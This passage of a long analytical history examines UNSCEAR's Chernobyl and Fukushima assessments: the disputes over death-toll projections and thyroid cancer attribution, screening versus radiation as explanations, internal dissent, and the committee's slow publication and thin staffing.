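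Later research partly tests one Belarusian argument, that radioactive material inside the body does several times more harm than the same dose from outside. In studies of exposed children in Ukraine and Belarus, a thyroid dose of 1 Gy raised the rate of thyroid cancer by about 200 per cent. Among people exposed as children to external radiation from the atomic bombs, the same dose raised it by 200 to 500 per cent at a similar age. The Belarusian scientists were right about the cancers, but they seem to have been wrong about the risk per gray for iodine in the thyroid. The comparison does not cover caesium or inhaled particles of reactor fuel.

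### The 2000 report and its reception

UNSCEAR's second assessment, *Exposures and effects of the Chernobyl accident* (2000), covered doses to about 380,000 recovery workers and five million residents. The Committee counted fewer than 1,800 thyroid cancers among people who had been under 18 in 1986. It concluded that people exposed to radioiodine as children and workers who received high doses faced an increased risk, but that most others did not need to fear serious health consequences.

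UNSCEAR's *Sources and Effects of Ionizing Radiation* (2011) says that scientists broadly accepted this, but that considerable public controversy remained in Belarus, Russia and Ukraine. Belarus and Ukraine did not yet have seats on the Committee. Ukraine had spent 15 per cent of its state budget on the aftermath in 1992, and a finding that radiation had harmed few people could weaken both countries' case for foreign aid. Residents who had lost their homes or become ill had little reason to be reassured by a low count.

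Michel Fernex, a Swiss doctor, complained that a 2002 UN report still gave 32 deaths, 200 people irradiated and 2,000 thyroid cancers "against all evidence". He attributed these figures to the IAEA and UNSCEAR. The figures are close to what doctors had observed by 2000, and are misleading only if read as a full account of the harm, as many readers would read them.

### From 4,000 deaths to 60,000

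In 2003 eight UN bodies, including the Committee, joined the three governments in the Chernobyl Forum, which was meant to produce statements that everyone could accept. WHO led the work on health and relied heavily on the Committee's 2000 report, so the Forum was not an independent check on that report. The Forum's *Chernobyl's Legacy* (2005) summarizes the results and makes recommendations to the three governments.

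In September 2005 the IAEA announced that up to 4,000 people could eventually die from the radiation. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, divides that figure into 47 emergency workers, nine children with thyroid cancer and 3,940 projected cancer deaths. Of the 47 workers, 19 survived acute radiation sickness and died later, mostly of causes the Committee does not attribute to radiation. The projection covers 200,000 early recovery workers, 116,000 evacuees and 270,000 residents of the most contaminated areas.

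In 2006 WHO published a figure of up to 9,000 deaths, according to UN News' *UN issues landmark health report on Chernobyl*. The figure included deaths in the other contaminated regions, where about five million people lived.

That April, Rebecca Harms, a German Green member of the European Parliament, published *The Other Report on Chernobyl (TORCH)*, which she had commissioned from two British scientists. Fairlie and Sumner (2006) projected 30,000 to 60,000 deaths worldwide. They called the IAEA's announcement misleading because the Forum's own health report had calculated 9,000 deaths. They also objected that it left out the rest of Europe, where more than half of the fallout had landed.

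GreenFacts' *Summary of average accumulated doses to affected populations from Chernobyl fallout*, a table taken from the Forum, gives average doses that make the three projections easier to compare.

1. The early workers received about 100 mSv each, the evacuees 33 mSv and the residents of the most contaminated areas at least 50 mSv. Their collective dose was therefore at least 37,300 person-sieverts.
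2. To get 3,940 deaths from that dose, the risk has to be about 10 per cent per sievert. This is twice the usual 5 per cent, so the Forum apparently did not halve the risk found in the bomb survivors.
3. Five million other residents received 10 to 20 mSv each. At 10 mSv, they add 50,000 person-sieverts and 5,000 deaths, which brings the total to about 9,000.
4. Fairlie and Sumner used a worldwide dose of 600,000 person-sieverts. At 5 to 10 per cent per sievert, that gives 30,000 to 60,000 deaths.

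| Estimate | People included | Collective dose (person-Sv) | Risk per sievert | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl Forum | 586,000 most exposed | About 37,000 | About 10% | About 4,000 |
| WHO | The same, plus 5 million residents | About 87,000 | About 10% | Up to 9,000 |
| TORCH | The whole world | 600,000 | 5–10% | 30,000–60,000 |

Most of the difference between the estimates comes from which people each one included. The doses and risks for the first two rows are rough reconstructions, but they suggest that the critics did not assume radiation was more dangerous than the UN bodies did, and at the lower end assumed it was less dangerous.

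The Forum's decision to stop its dose estimate in 2006, which Fairlie and Sumner criticized, matters less. The Committee later calculated that people had received about 80 per cent of their lifetime dose by 2005.

Their worldwide dose also came from an official source, papers by Burton Bennett, who chaired the Chernobyl Forum. One is *Assessment by UNSCEAR of Worldwide Doses from the Chernobyl Accident*.

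### The 2008 annex and the refusal to project

The Committee finished its third assessment in 2008 but did not publish it until February 2011. The UN Information Service's *New Report on Health Effects due to Radiation from the Chernobyl Accident* (2011) acknowledged the delay without explaining it. Mikhail Balonov, a radiation scientist from St Petersburg, was the lead author. The Committee worked with scientists from all three affected countries and used peer-reviewed studies and official data, along with conference papers it judged sound. Guskova and Mettler, who had worked on the earlier findings, also contributed to the annex.

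The new dose estimates covered far more people than those of 2000.

| Group | People | Average thyroid dose (mGy) | Average whole-body dose to 2005 (mSv) | Collective dose (person-Sv) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery workers | 530,000 | No reliable average | 117 | 61,200 |
| Evacuees | 115,000 | 490 | 31 | 3,600 |
| Residents of contaminated areas | 6.4 million | 102 | 9 | 58,900 |
| All residents of Belarus, Ukraine and 19 Russian regions | 98 million | 16 | 1.3 | 125,000 |
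| Most of the rest of Europe | 500 million | 1.3 | 0.3 | 130,000 |

The fourth row includes the third. The workers' average covers doses up to 1990.

The Committee counted 6,848 thyroid cancers between 1991 and 2005 among people who were under 18 at the time of the accident. It attributed a substantial fraction of them to radiation. Only fifteen were fatal, because thyroid cancer usually responds well to treatment. The Committee also found signs of increased leukaemia and cataracts among workers who received higher doses. In the general population, it found no persuasive evidence of any other radiation effect.

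The Committee then declined to project a death toll for people who had received low doses, "because of unacceptable uncertainties in the predictions". Such a projection would apply risks from a single large exposure in Japan to small exposures spread over years in Europe. It would also require guesses about future smoking, medical care and life expectancy. The Committee thought the result could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. It also worried that people would confuse projected victims with the 28 whose names and diagnoses doctors knew. In 2012 it advised against such calculations in general, for the same reasons.

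But anyone can estimate deaths by multiplying the Committee's doses by a risk per sievert. The public's lifetime dose is perhaps 25 per cent higher than its total to 2005, which gives about 384,000 person-sieverts for all the groups. At a risk of 5 per cent per sievert, that is about 19,000 deaths. More than 8,000 of them would be among the 500 million Europeans whose average dose of 0.3 mSv over twenty years is less than they receive from natural sources in two months. Those deaths would not occur if such small doses do no harm.

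Refusing to project future deaths can still understate the harm, because many people will treat the observed deaths as the total. Fairlie and Sumner had called collective dose "an indispensable tool" for estimating future effects. UNSCEAR's own wording partly supports this objection. In a technical appendix, it says that the projected cancers are very few compared with ordinary cancers but "could potentially be substantial in absolute terms". Its general conclusions omit that sentence and emphasize that most people need not live in fear.

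On the usual assumption, a dose of 9 mSv adds about one chance in 2,200 of dying from cancer. That gives one resident little reason to be afraid, but across 6.4 million residents it comes to about 2,900 deaths. The Committee could have published a range from zero to the result of the straight-line model and stated the assumptions behind each end, much as its experts did for leukaemia in 1958. Newspapers would probably have quoted the top of the range, but by then they could already quote figures of 4,000 and 60,000 deaths.

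### A quarter of the thyroid cancers

In 2016 the Committee asked its secretariat to update the thyroid figures. The representatives of Belarus, Russia and Ukraine arranged for the secretariat to receive official data, and UNSCEAR's *Evaluation of Data on Thyroid Cancer in Regions Affected by the Chernobyl Accident* (2018) gives the results. From 1991 to 2015 doctors registered 19,233 thyroid cancers among people who had been under 18 at the time of the accident. Of these, 11,489 were in Ukraine, 5,906 in Belarus and 1,838 in the four most contaminated Russian regions.

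The total was 2.8 times the count up to 2005, but thyroid cancer becomes more common with age, and the youngest of these people were by then nearly thirty. Doctors were also checking for it more thoroughly. Among 12,514 Ukrainians who had regular ultrasound scans, the rate of thyroid cancer was about thirty times that of other Ukrainians of the same age.

The Committee therefore estimated what share of the cases radiation had caused:

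1. Children and adolescents in the contaminated areas who were not evacuated received an average thyroid dose of 170 mGy, or 0.17 Gy.
2. Studies in Ukraine and Belarus suggested that each gray added about 200 per cent to the normal rate of thyroid cancer. A dose of 0.17 Gy therefore added about 34 per cent.
3. For every 100 cancers that would have happened anyway, there were 34 more. Radiation caused 34 of the 134, or about a quarter.

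The same steps attribute about 60 per cent of cancers to radiation among evacuated children, whose average dose was 900 mGy. In the main Ukrainian study, the increase per gray could plausibly have been between 43 and 634 per cent, so radiation's share for those who stayed could be between 7 and 50 per cent. Applied to the 19,233 cancers, that range gives roughly 1,300 to 9,600 caused by radiation, and the estimate of a quarter gives about 4,800. The Committee warned that the true range was wider still, because the doses were also uncertain.

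The calculation also uses a dose of 170 mGy, which is an average for contaminated areas, although most of the cancers come from the whole of Belarus and Ukraine, where the average was lower. An average of 50 mGy, for example, would reduce the share attributed to radiation to 9 per cent. However, an earlier study by Peter Jacob and colleagues suggests that the calculated share is too low. They attributed to radiation about 60 per cent of cases in Belarus and 30 per cent in Ukraine up to 2001, when the effect was probably stronger.

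The UN Information Service's announcement, *UN Scientific Committee launches a new evaluation of thyroid cancer data* (2018), said that one in four of about 20,000 thyroid cancer cases was attributable to radiation, but left out the range given in the paper. The Committee was willing to publish an estimate of radiation-induced cancers with at least a sevenfold uncertainty. It had a better basis for this estimate than for a total death toll, because researchers had already observed the increase in thyroid cancer and linked it to individual doses.

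### What the evidence can still decide

The Committee was clearly late on thyroid cancer. Its first full account came a decade after the rise began in Belarus, when doctors no longer needed help recognizing it. A short interim paper in 1992 or 1993 could have presented the Belarusian cases, the objection that screening explained the rise, and the evidence against that objection.

UNSCEAR's judgement in 2000 that most residents faced little individual risk has held up better. By 2008 researchers had found no persuasive evidence of an increase in childhood leukaemia, or in solid cancers other than thyroid cancer, in the general population. This is good evidence against risks far above the standard estimates, but it does not rule out harm, because the studies were too weak to detect the increase those estimates predict.

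Some of the critics' forecasts also look too high. Fairlie and Sumner cited estimates of 18,000 to 66,000 additional thyroid cancers in Belarus. The lower estimate assumed that the risk would last forty years. By 2015, 29 years after the accident, Belarus had registered fewer than 6,000 thyroid cancers from all causes among people exposed before age 18. Including people exposed as adults would raise the count, but researchers have found little sign that the accident increased their risk.

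The total number of deaths the accident caused among residents will probably never be known. If one person in five dies of cancer, about 1.3 million people in the contaminated areas would die of it even without the accident, and the projected 2,900 deaths would be added to that. Chance typically changes the total by only about 1,000, so a perfect comparison could reveal the excess. But researchers would have to know the normal number of cancer deaths to within a fraction of one per cent, in three countries where life expectancy fell sharply after the accident.

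Studies of the recovery workers are more likely to give an answer. At a risk of 5 per cent per sievert, their doses would add about 3,000 cancer deaths to the roughly 106,000 expected without the radiation, an increase of 3 per cent. Two Russian studies have reported that workers with higher doses were more likely to die of solid cancers. Comparing workers with one another avoids the problem that they have medical examinations every year and the general public does not. The main obstacle is that some of the workers' recorded doses could be wrong by a factor of five.

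## Fukushima: a rapid assessment under public dispute

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant on Japan's north-east coast, and three of its reactors suffered severe core damage. They released about a tenth as much iodine-131 into the air as Chernobyl had, and about a fifth as much caesium-137. Winds carried much of this material out over the Pacific. UNSCEAR had taken until 2000 to publish a full account of the thyroid cancers after Chernobyl. This time it decided in May 2011 to assess the accident, and it presented its findings to the General Assembly in October 2013.

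### Eighty experts and borrowed measurements

More than 80 experts from 18 countries and five international organizations worked on the assessment, according to UNSCEAR (2014), the full text of the Committee's 2013 report. Germany, Sweden and Switzerland gave money, and Japan lent an expert to the secretariat in Vienna. Experts divided the work on releases, public doses, workers and health under a coordination group. They had interim findings by May 2012, stopped accepting most new data that October and brought a draft to the annual session in May 2013. The Committee delayed several other evaluations to make room for the work.

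Most of the measurements came from the Japanese government and the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran the plant. Others came from foreign governments, UN agencies, the organization that monitors the nuclear test ban, academic journals and non-governmental groups. The US military checked 8,380 of its own people in Japan and found measurable radioactivity in about 3 per cent. The highest thyroid dose was 6.5 mGy. The Committee had far more independent evidence about Fukushima than it ever had about the Soviet plant at Mayak.

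There were few measurements of iodine-131 in the first days, when it mattered most. The disaster had disabled most automatic monitors in Fukushima Prefecture, and the isotope decays so quickly that there was little time to measure it in people. In late March officials scanned the thyroids of 1,080 children, and the highest dose was 35 mSv, according to an interim statement by UNSCEAR. For people who had stayed at home, the Committee's experts started from radioactivity measured on the ground and used a computer model of the plume to infer what had been in the air. For evacuees in the first days, they had to rely on the model directly.

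### Lower doses in the second report

The Committee published three short updates and then, on 9 March 2021, an advance copy of a new assessment, the 2020/2021 report. More than 30 experts from twelve member states and one observer contributed, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The table compares the highest average doses for any district or group of evacuees in the first year. The earlier whole-body figures also appear in *WHO Reports and UNSCEAR 2013 Report*, a guide for the public from Japan's Ministry of the Environment.

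| Group | 2013 report | 2020/2021 report |
|---|---|---|
| Evacuated adults, whole body | 9.3 mSv | 5.5 mSv |
| Evacuated one-year-olds, whole body | 13 mSv | 7.8 mSv |
| Adults who stayed in Fukushima Prefecture, whole body | 4.3 mSv | 3.8 mSv |
| Evacuated one-year-olds, thyroid | About 80 mGy | 30 mGy |

Much of the reduction came from lower estimates of the dose from food. In 2013 the Committee attributed up to half of the infants' thyroid dose to what they ate, although it acknowledged that measurements in people suggested internal thyroid doses three to five times lower than its estimates. As evidence grew that it had overestimated doses from food, UNSCEAR decided in 2018 to recalculate. By then researchers had also analysed filter tapes from air-pollution stations, which gave caesium concentrations at 101 locations but iodine-131 at only four, and measured long-lived iodine-129 in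 nearly 1,000 soil samples to infer how much iodine-131 had landed with it.

About 25,000 people had worked at the plant by October 2012. Their average dose was 12 mSv, and 0.7 per cent of them received more than 100 mSv. Twelve of the most exposed workers received 2 to 12 Gy to the thyroid, mostly from iodine they inhaled. The Committee recalculated doses for groups of workers, including some it picked at random, and mostly agreed with the Japanese figures. But it found that the records left out short-lived iodine, which could make doses from inhaled material about 20 per cent too low, and that some workers had shared dosimeters in the first weeks. Japan later revised the doses of 621 workers, according to UNSCEAR (2015).

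In 2013 the Committee expected no discernible rise in radiation-related disease among the public, but said an increased risk of thyroid cancer could be inferred for infants and children. If enough children had received doses near the top of its range, researchers might detect the increase. By 2021 the Committee thought a detectable increase unlikely in any age group, according to Japan's Ministry of the Environment. Gillian Hirth, who chaired the Committee, said nobody had documented harm to residents' health directly attributable to the radiation, UNIS Vienna reported.

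The Committee considered damage to mental and social well-being the most important health effect, though estimating that damage was outside its mandate. Evacuation cut some people's radiation doses by up to 90 per cent, but it also caused a number of deaths.

### What the public heard

The UN publicized the Committee's findings at the end of the May 2013 session, in UN Information Service's *No Immediate Health Risks from Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2013), but the detailed annex containing the evidence followed only in April 2014. In October 2013 Anand Grover, the UN's special rapporteur on the right to health, disputed a conclusion that "there is nothing to worry about", according to Japan Times' *Human rights experts rap U.N. report on Fukushima radiation* (2013). The Committee's report to the General Assembly contained no such sentence. The UN General Assembly's *Summary record of the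 14th meeting* (2013) shows that the next day the Committee's chair, Carl-Magnus Larsson, told delegates that a small increase in cancer risk could be inferred. Few people would have guessed this from a headline about "no immediate health risks".

In *Japanese civil society requests that the reports of the United Nations Scientific* (2013), the Tokyo-based group Human Rights Now and 63 other Japanese organizations asked for UNSCEAR's reports to be revised. Human Rights Now repeated the request a year later with groups from seven other countries. The Permanent Mission of Japan to the UN complained to the General Assembly that some articles had misunderstood the Committee's findings on workers' internal doses.

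In 2015 the Committee published a reply to its critics, in English and Japanese. It explained that "no discernible increase" meant current methods would probably not detect extra cases in future disease statistics, not that there would be none. This explanation was clear, but it would have been more useful in the press release two years earlier. The Committee declined to convert its estimate of the collective dose into a number of expected cancers, citing its 2012 advice on attribution. It also did not promise residents that going home would not raise their risk of cancer, as some other critics had asked.

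### The Belgian protest

Some of the criticism came from inside the Committee. After the May 2013 session, Hans Vanmarcke, who headed the Belgian delegation, gave radiation specialists in Brussels a critical account of the draft. *Shocked UNSCEAR members in Belgium protest* (Molitor 2013), an article for the broadcaster RTBF, reported that the Belgians had threatened not to sign and that some had considered walking out. They thought the draft was written to minimize the accident. They complained that average doses hid the people who had received the most, and that the Japanese government and TEPCO had refused to disclose details about the workers. They also objected to delegates who wanted to suggest that doses below 100 mSv have no effect.

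According to Molitor, British and Australian members supported them, while experts from Russia, Belarus, the United States, Poland and Argentina took the other side. He noticed a resemblance to the geopolitics of nuclear power, though it is imperfect, since Belgium also had reactors and Vanmarcke worked for its nuclear research centre. Russians and Americans were on the same side of this dispute, so the old rivals were no longer checking each other.

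The Committee offered to include the objections in a revised draft. The published report mentions a risk of thyroid cancer in children and says that some infants may have received 100 mGy or more, but without the earlier draft we cannot tell whether the Belgians' objections led to those sentences. The Committee had printed rejected proposals and votes in footnotes in 1958, but its 2013 report to the General Assembly recorded no dissent, so the public learned of the dispute from a journalist.

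Vanmarcke remained on the Committee after the protest, becoming vice-chair in 2015 and chair in January 2017, according to Focus on Belgium. While chair, he listed an "unhelpful controversy about low-dose risks" among his reflections in *Future of Radiation Protection* (Vanmarcke, 2018). The other delegations may have respected a colleague who had argued with them. A critic might say that the Committee had co-opted him, but the first explanation is at least as likely.

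### Ultrasound scans for 300,000 children

Fukushima Prefecture began scanning children's thyroids in October 2011. It invited everyone who had been 18 or under at the time of the accident, about 360,000 people, and later added children who had been in the womb at the time. Doctors use ultrasound to look for nodules (solid lumps) and cysts (sacs of fluid). A nodule larger than 5 mm or a cyst larger than 20 mm leads to a second examination, in which doctors may take cells with a needle. Doctors repeat the scans every two years up to age 20 and every five years after that.

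In the first round, which was mostly complete by early 2014, doctors scanned about 300,000 children and found 116 confirmed or suspected cancers. In the second round, they found 71 more among about 270,000. By February 2025 there were 350 suspected cases, of which surgery had confirmed 293, according to a headline on the blog that carries Molitor's article in English. These totals exclude several dozen people whose cancers were found outside the survey.

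Without screening, doctors in Japan diagnose about three thyroid cancers a year per million people of this age. The first round of screening found about 386 per million. Both sides accept that this is far above the usual rate, but they dispute how much of the excess resulted from the screening itself.

### The case that screening found silent cancers

Many small thyroid cancers grow slowly or stop growing. In South Korea, thyroid cancer diagnoses rose about fifteenfold between 1993 and 2011 as clinics began offering ultrasound scans to healthy adults, while deaths from the disease hardly changed. UNSCEAR pointed to autopsies, which have found symptomless thyroid cancers in up to 35 per cent of people in some places. That comparison is weak for Fukushima because most of the autopsies were on adults.

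Better evidence comes from Aomori, Yamanashi and Nagasaki, three Japanese prefectures far from the plant, where researchers scanned 4,365 children with similar equipment. Nodules and cysts were more common than in Fukushima, and the researchers found one cancer. Fukushima's first-round rate would predict 1.7 cancers in a group that size. The result is consistent with the screening explanation, but one case is too few to rule out a much lower cancer rate in the three prefectures.

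The Committee also relied on timing. According to Japan's Ministry of the Environment, doctors found the Fukushima cancers one to three years after exposure, whereas the increase after Chernobyl began after four to five years. This is a good argument about the first round of screening, though specialists had been wrong about the delay once before, in Belarus. It does not apply to the cancers found in later rounds.

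If screening is the main cause, it has itself done harm. By May 2022 surgeons had removed all or part of the thyroid from 227 people, according to the Japanese website Synodos. Children have often had their scans at school, and in a 2018 survey 80 per cent of families did not know the examination had disadvantages. The World Health Organization's cancer agency suggests considering long-term monitoring at thyroid doses of 100 to 500 mGy, well above the average doses the Committee estimated.

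### The case that radiation caused some of them

In October 2015 the epidemiologist Toshihide Tsuda and colleagues argued in the journal Epidemiology that screening could not explain the excess. In the central part of the prefecture they found 605 cancers per million children, 50 times the 12 per million they expected from screening. They calculated the expected figure by counting four years' worth of ordinary cases, because they assumed that a scan finds a cancer four years before it would otherwise be diagnosed.

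The result depends heavily on the four years. Thyroid cancer becomes much more common in adulthood, so the expected number is far higher if a scan can find a cancer twenty or thirty years early. No number of years would be correct if some of the cancers would never have caused symptoms. Tsuda's team also compared districts within Fukushima, which avoids this problem because all the children had scans. The central district had 2.6 times the rate of the reference district, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.99 to 7.0.

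The second round gave their argument more support. Of the 71 people with suspected cancer, 65 had been cleared in the first round. If the first scans had only uncovered existing tumours, doctors should have found few new ones two or three years later. Defenders of the screening explanation reply that the children were older by then, and that more tumours become large enough to detect in the late teens. The rate was also highest where fallout was heaviest, at about 49 per 100,000 in the evacuated municipalities compared with 16 in the western region of Aizu. But Aizu had only five cases, and by a rough calculation the true ratio between the two rates could be anywhere from 1.2 to 9. In 2019 the prefecture's expert subcommittee found no link between these cancers and radiation.

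Surgeons in Fukushima reported that the cancer had reached the lymph nodes in nearly four-fifths of 125 patients they operated on. Critics take this as proof that the operations were necessary, and some of them surely were. But thyroid cancer in young people often spreads to the lymph nodes and very rarely kills them, so the finding is little help in estimating how many patients would have become ill without surgery, and it doesn't show what caused the cancers.

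### How much depends on the dose

The table applies the increase found after Chernobyl, about 200 per cent per gray, to Fukushima's 293 confirmed cancers.

| Average thyroid dose | Added to the normal rate | Cancers caused by radiation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mGy | 2% | 6 |
| 100 mGy | 20% | 49 |
| 500 mGy | 100% | 147 |

The Committee's estimates for the whole prefecture imply a result near the top row. Chance alone typically moves a total of 293 by about 17, so nobody could detect six additional cases. The risk per gray is uncertain by a factor of three or more, but that would not change the conclusion. Radiation could have caused a large share of the cancers only if the Committee had badly underestimated the doses.

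Some critics plotted cancer rates against the Committee's doses and found a slope 50 to 100 times steeper than after Chernobyl. They took this as proof that the doses are 50 to 100 times too low. But an average dose of 10 mGy would then become at least 500 mGy. That is three times the average for children who stayed in the contaminated areas around Chernobyl, although Fukushima released only a tenth as much iodine. Screening is a simpler explanation. Regular scans raised the rate of diagnosis about thirtyfold in Ukraine. If they did the same in Fukushima, radiation that increases the rate by a given percentage would add about thirty times as many cases per gray as it would without screening.

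### Observations that would separate the explanations

Fukushima has no comparison group like the children born after the Chernobyl accident, whose low rate of thyroid cancer settled whether radiation or screening explained the rise in cases there. The Fukushima survey excludes children born after 1 April 2012, and scanning them would mean finding, and probably operating on, cancers that might never have harmed them.

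A survey of 300,000 unexposed children elsewhere in Japan would have the same drawback. It would clearly show whether radiation had doubled the rate in Fukushima, but would probably miss a 20% increase.

Knowing individual doses would help show whether radiation caused the cancers, without further scans. If it did, people with cancer should have received higher doses than others of the same age and sex who had the same number of scans. Researchers can estimate a person's dose from where they were in March 2011 and what they ate, but only about a quarter of the prefecture's residents returned the questionnaire about their movements.

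Age is another clue to whether radiation caused the cancers, since the youngest children were the most vulnerable after Chernobyl. In the first round of screening in Fukushima, nobody found to have cancer had been under six at the time of the accident. If people exposed as infants developed many more cancers than unexposed people of the same age, that would count against the Committee's conclusion.

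A tumour's genes can also give some evidence of its cause. Cancers caused by radiation after Chernobyl often contained genes that had broken and rejoined, such as RET. Researchers tested 68 tumours from Fukushima and found that 43 had a different mutation, in the gene BRAF, that is common in ordinary adult thyroid cancer. This supports the screening explanation, but less than it first appears, because BRAF mutations also become more common with age and most of the Fukushima patients were teenagers.

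### Disputed assumptions and possible errors

Japanese scientists have examined the 2020/2021 report line by line, and one critic claims to have found more than 100 problems in its thyroid dose estimates alone. The main ones concern how much iodine people absorbed.

The Committee halved its estimate of the thyroid dose per unit of iodine-131, reasoning that the Japanese diet is rich in ordinary iodine, which reduces how much radioactive iodine the thyroid absorbs. Critics cite a 2019 survey that found Japanese schoolchildren's iodine intake adequate but not excessive. The Committee also assumed that staying indoors halved the dose from breathing, although results in the research it cited ranged from almost complete protection to none. If both assumptions were wrong, doses from inhaled iodine could be up to four times higher, which would matter to the families concerned but is far less than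 a factor of 50. The highest infant average would rise from 30 mGy to at most 120 mGy.

Shinichi Kurokawa, a retired accelerator physicist, objects to the model of the plume. His letters criticising another study, of residents' doses in Date City, preceded the retraction of two papers in 2020. He argues that the model missed the first plume to reach Fukushima City, on 15 and 16 March, and so underestimated airborne iodine-131 there by a factor of about 100. The Committee acknowledged that the model, used alone, sometimes underestimated concentrations in the centre and west of the prefecture by orders of magnitude. Ground measurements limit the effect of such an error on dose estimates for people who stayed put. Evacuees' estimates depend more on the model, so his criticism is most serious for them.

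The Committee's best defence is the scan of 1,080 children. *UNSCEAR 2020/2021 Report* (2023), from Japan's Ministry of the Environment, calls the Committee's estimates and the measured doses "almost the same", but the ministry's figures show a gap. For the youngest children, measured thyroid doses averaged 4.6 mGy in Iwaki, 4.5 in Kawamata and 7.1 in Iitate, while the Committee had estimated 2.6, 2.1 and 2.8. The measured doses were roughly twice the estimates, which gives the critics some support, but they were all still low.

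Critics do not trust these measurements either. Kataoka, in *UNSCEAR 2020 Annual Report*, a commentary for Japan's Citizens' Nuclear Information Center, objects that officials took them late and only outside the 30-kilometre zone. Officials also subtracted a background reading taken at the child's shoulder, where clothes could still be contaminated, and more than half of the results came out at zero or below. This could hide moderate doses, but it is less likely to have hidden doses of hundreds of milligrays in most of the children.

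Averages can also hide a few high doses. In one of the Committee's 40 evacuation scenarios, the mean thyroid dose was about 30 mGy, but one person in twenty received more than about 100 mGy and the highest dose was about 700 mGy. The Committee published that distribution in an attachment, where few residents would have found it.

### Reliance on the Japanese state

The German branch of International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW) criticized the 2013 report for trusting TEPCO and for using a low estimate of the total release, made at Japan's own atomic energy agency. UNSCEAR answered that TEPCO was the only source for the workers' doses. It also said that it chose the release estimate because it matched the radioactivity measured on Japanese soil, and that a larger estimate would have implied more radioactivity on land than anyone had found. Later estimates tended to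 fall in the lower part of the published range.

Keith Baverstock, a former radiation adviser at WHO's European office, went further and said the report could not be considered a scientific appraisal, according to BCCJ Acumen's *Expert slams UN report on Fukushima nuclear disaster* (2015). He had helped bring the thyroid cancers in Belarus to the world's attention in 1992. He and others thought the experts had conflicts of interest, and IPPNW also objected to a Japanese government donation. The Committee replied that national representatives had proposed experts for their competence, that everyone had declared possible conflicts, and that several other countries had paid into the same fund.

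For the 2020/2021 report, the secretariat also reviewed the declarations and found no conflicts. But a separate working group of Japanese scientists helped to review the research, and critics accuse the group of favouring papers that found no effect. The Committee would have struggled without people who read Japanese and knew the data, but it could have let outsiders check the accusation by publishing the declarations and a list of the papers it rejected, with reasons.

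### Public meetings and a court case

The Committee's representatives visited Japan several times to explain their work. They presented the 2013 report and a later update in Iwaki, on the Fukushima coast. Two days earlier, according to JAIF, the Japanese nuclear industry's association, a vice-minister had praised both as neutral science. The representatives returned in July 2022 with the 2020/2021 report. These visits let residents question the people who produced the figures, and meetings with Japanese researchers helped the Committee keep up with new data. There is little sign that the visits won over the critics, some of whom still wanted neutral scientists to write a new report.

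In January 2022 six young people who had developed thyroid cancer sued TEPCO in Tokyo. The Committee's conclusion about the whole prefecture cannot settle their claims, because the chance that radiation caused a particular cancer depends on the dose. Based on the Chernobyl figures, that chance is about 6 per cent after a dose of 30 mGy and 58 per cent after 700 mGy. The court would need to know each plaintiff's dose from March 2011, but officials measured few children's thyroids that month.

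## Slow cycles, small budgets and little publicity

The public meetings in Fukushima were unusual for a committee that had done most of its work with little publicity. At its fiftieth anniversary in 2006, Hans Blix joked that UNSCEAR was "one of the least understood acronyms in the world", according to UN News' *UN committee that seeks to make world safe from radiation*. In the same speech he called it the authoritative voice of the UN system on radiation exposure. The Committee may have kept its authority partly because so few people paid attention to it, or it may have been respected despite its obscurity and would have been more useful if it had been better known.

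### The gaps between reports

The Committee's reputation rests less on its yearly accounts to the General Assembly than on its larger reports.

| Period | Main reports | Longest gap before a report |
|---|---|---|
| 1958–1972 | 1958, 1962, 1964, 1966, 1969, 1972 | 4 years |
| 1973–1988 | 1977, 1982, 1986, 1988 | 5 years |
| 1989–2001 | 1993, 1994, 1996, 2000, 2001 | 5 years |
| 2002–2011 | 2006, 2008 | 5 years |
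| 2012–2024 | 2012, 2013, 2016, 2017, 2019, 2020/2021, 2024 | 4 years |

UNSCEAR's reports often appear later than the year in their titles. The annexes of the 2006 report came out in 2008 and 2009, so the Committee published no major review for about seven years after 2001.

| Report | Annual session | Published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006, first volume | June 2006 | July 2008 | 2 years |
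| 2006, second volume | June 2006 | July 2009 | 3 years |
| 2008, Chernobyl annex | July 2008 | February 2011 | 2 years 7 months |
| 2013, Fukushima annex | May 2013 | April 2014 | 11 months |
| 2024, first volume | May 2024 | December 2025 | 19 months |

In October 2009, Norman Gentner, then the Committee's chair, suggested replacing the "weighty tomes" it published every four or five years with shorter documents (United Nations, *Fourth Committee Delegates Urge More Funding for Scientific Committee*, 2009). He told delegates that the Committee would ideally meet two to four times a year, because a "sort of magic happens" when leading scientists argue face to face, but that this would be enormously expensive. The early Committee had come closer to his ideal, with 22 sessions between 1956 and its 1972 report.

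In 2018 the UN General Assembly asked the secretariat to try to publish reports in the same calendar year as their approval. The 2024 report missed that target.

### One scientist and two assistants

The UN abolished one of the secretariat's two professional posts in 1992. For most of the next two decades, one scientist with two support staff prepared reviews on subjects from reactor discharges to cell biology. Malcolm Crick, who held the remaining post in 2007, said that nobody could cover all those disciplines alone and that the arrangement made errors more likely, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General's Input Sought on Financial, Administrative Implications of Scientific Committee's Increased Membership* (2007).

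UNSCEAR's funding also fell. Physics Today's *Radiation Assessment at Risk* (2002) put the combined budget for 2002 and 2003 at $674,000, about half what it had been a decade earlier. Funding for outside consultants had dropped from $180,000 to $52,000 by 2000–01, and the UN then halved it. The Committee cancelled its 2002 session and planned to meet only once in 2002–03.

Insiders disagreed about the cause. Gentner, then running the secretariat, blamed general budget cuts at the UN and said the Committee was especially vulnerable because it had no secretary when the budget was negotiated. Zbigniew Jaworowski, Poland's representative, thought it was punishment for the 2000 report, which had found few health effects among people exposed to fallout from Chernobyl. The dates mostly support Gentner's explanation. The UN had abolished the post eight years before that report, and most of the consultants'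 money had gone by the time it appeared. Only the last cut could have been a reprisal, and Jaworowski offered no evidence of that beyond the timing.

The UN did not pay for most of the work. Australia's delegate pointed out in 2009 that member states sent more than 100 experts to each session at no cost to the organization. But only one professional organized their work and edited the results. When that person needed more than 60 days of leave during a personal crisis, the Committee had to postpone its 2009 session to April 2010. Volcanic ash from Iceland then grounded flights across Europe, and delegates did not meet until that August, 25 months after their previous session.

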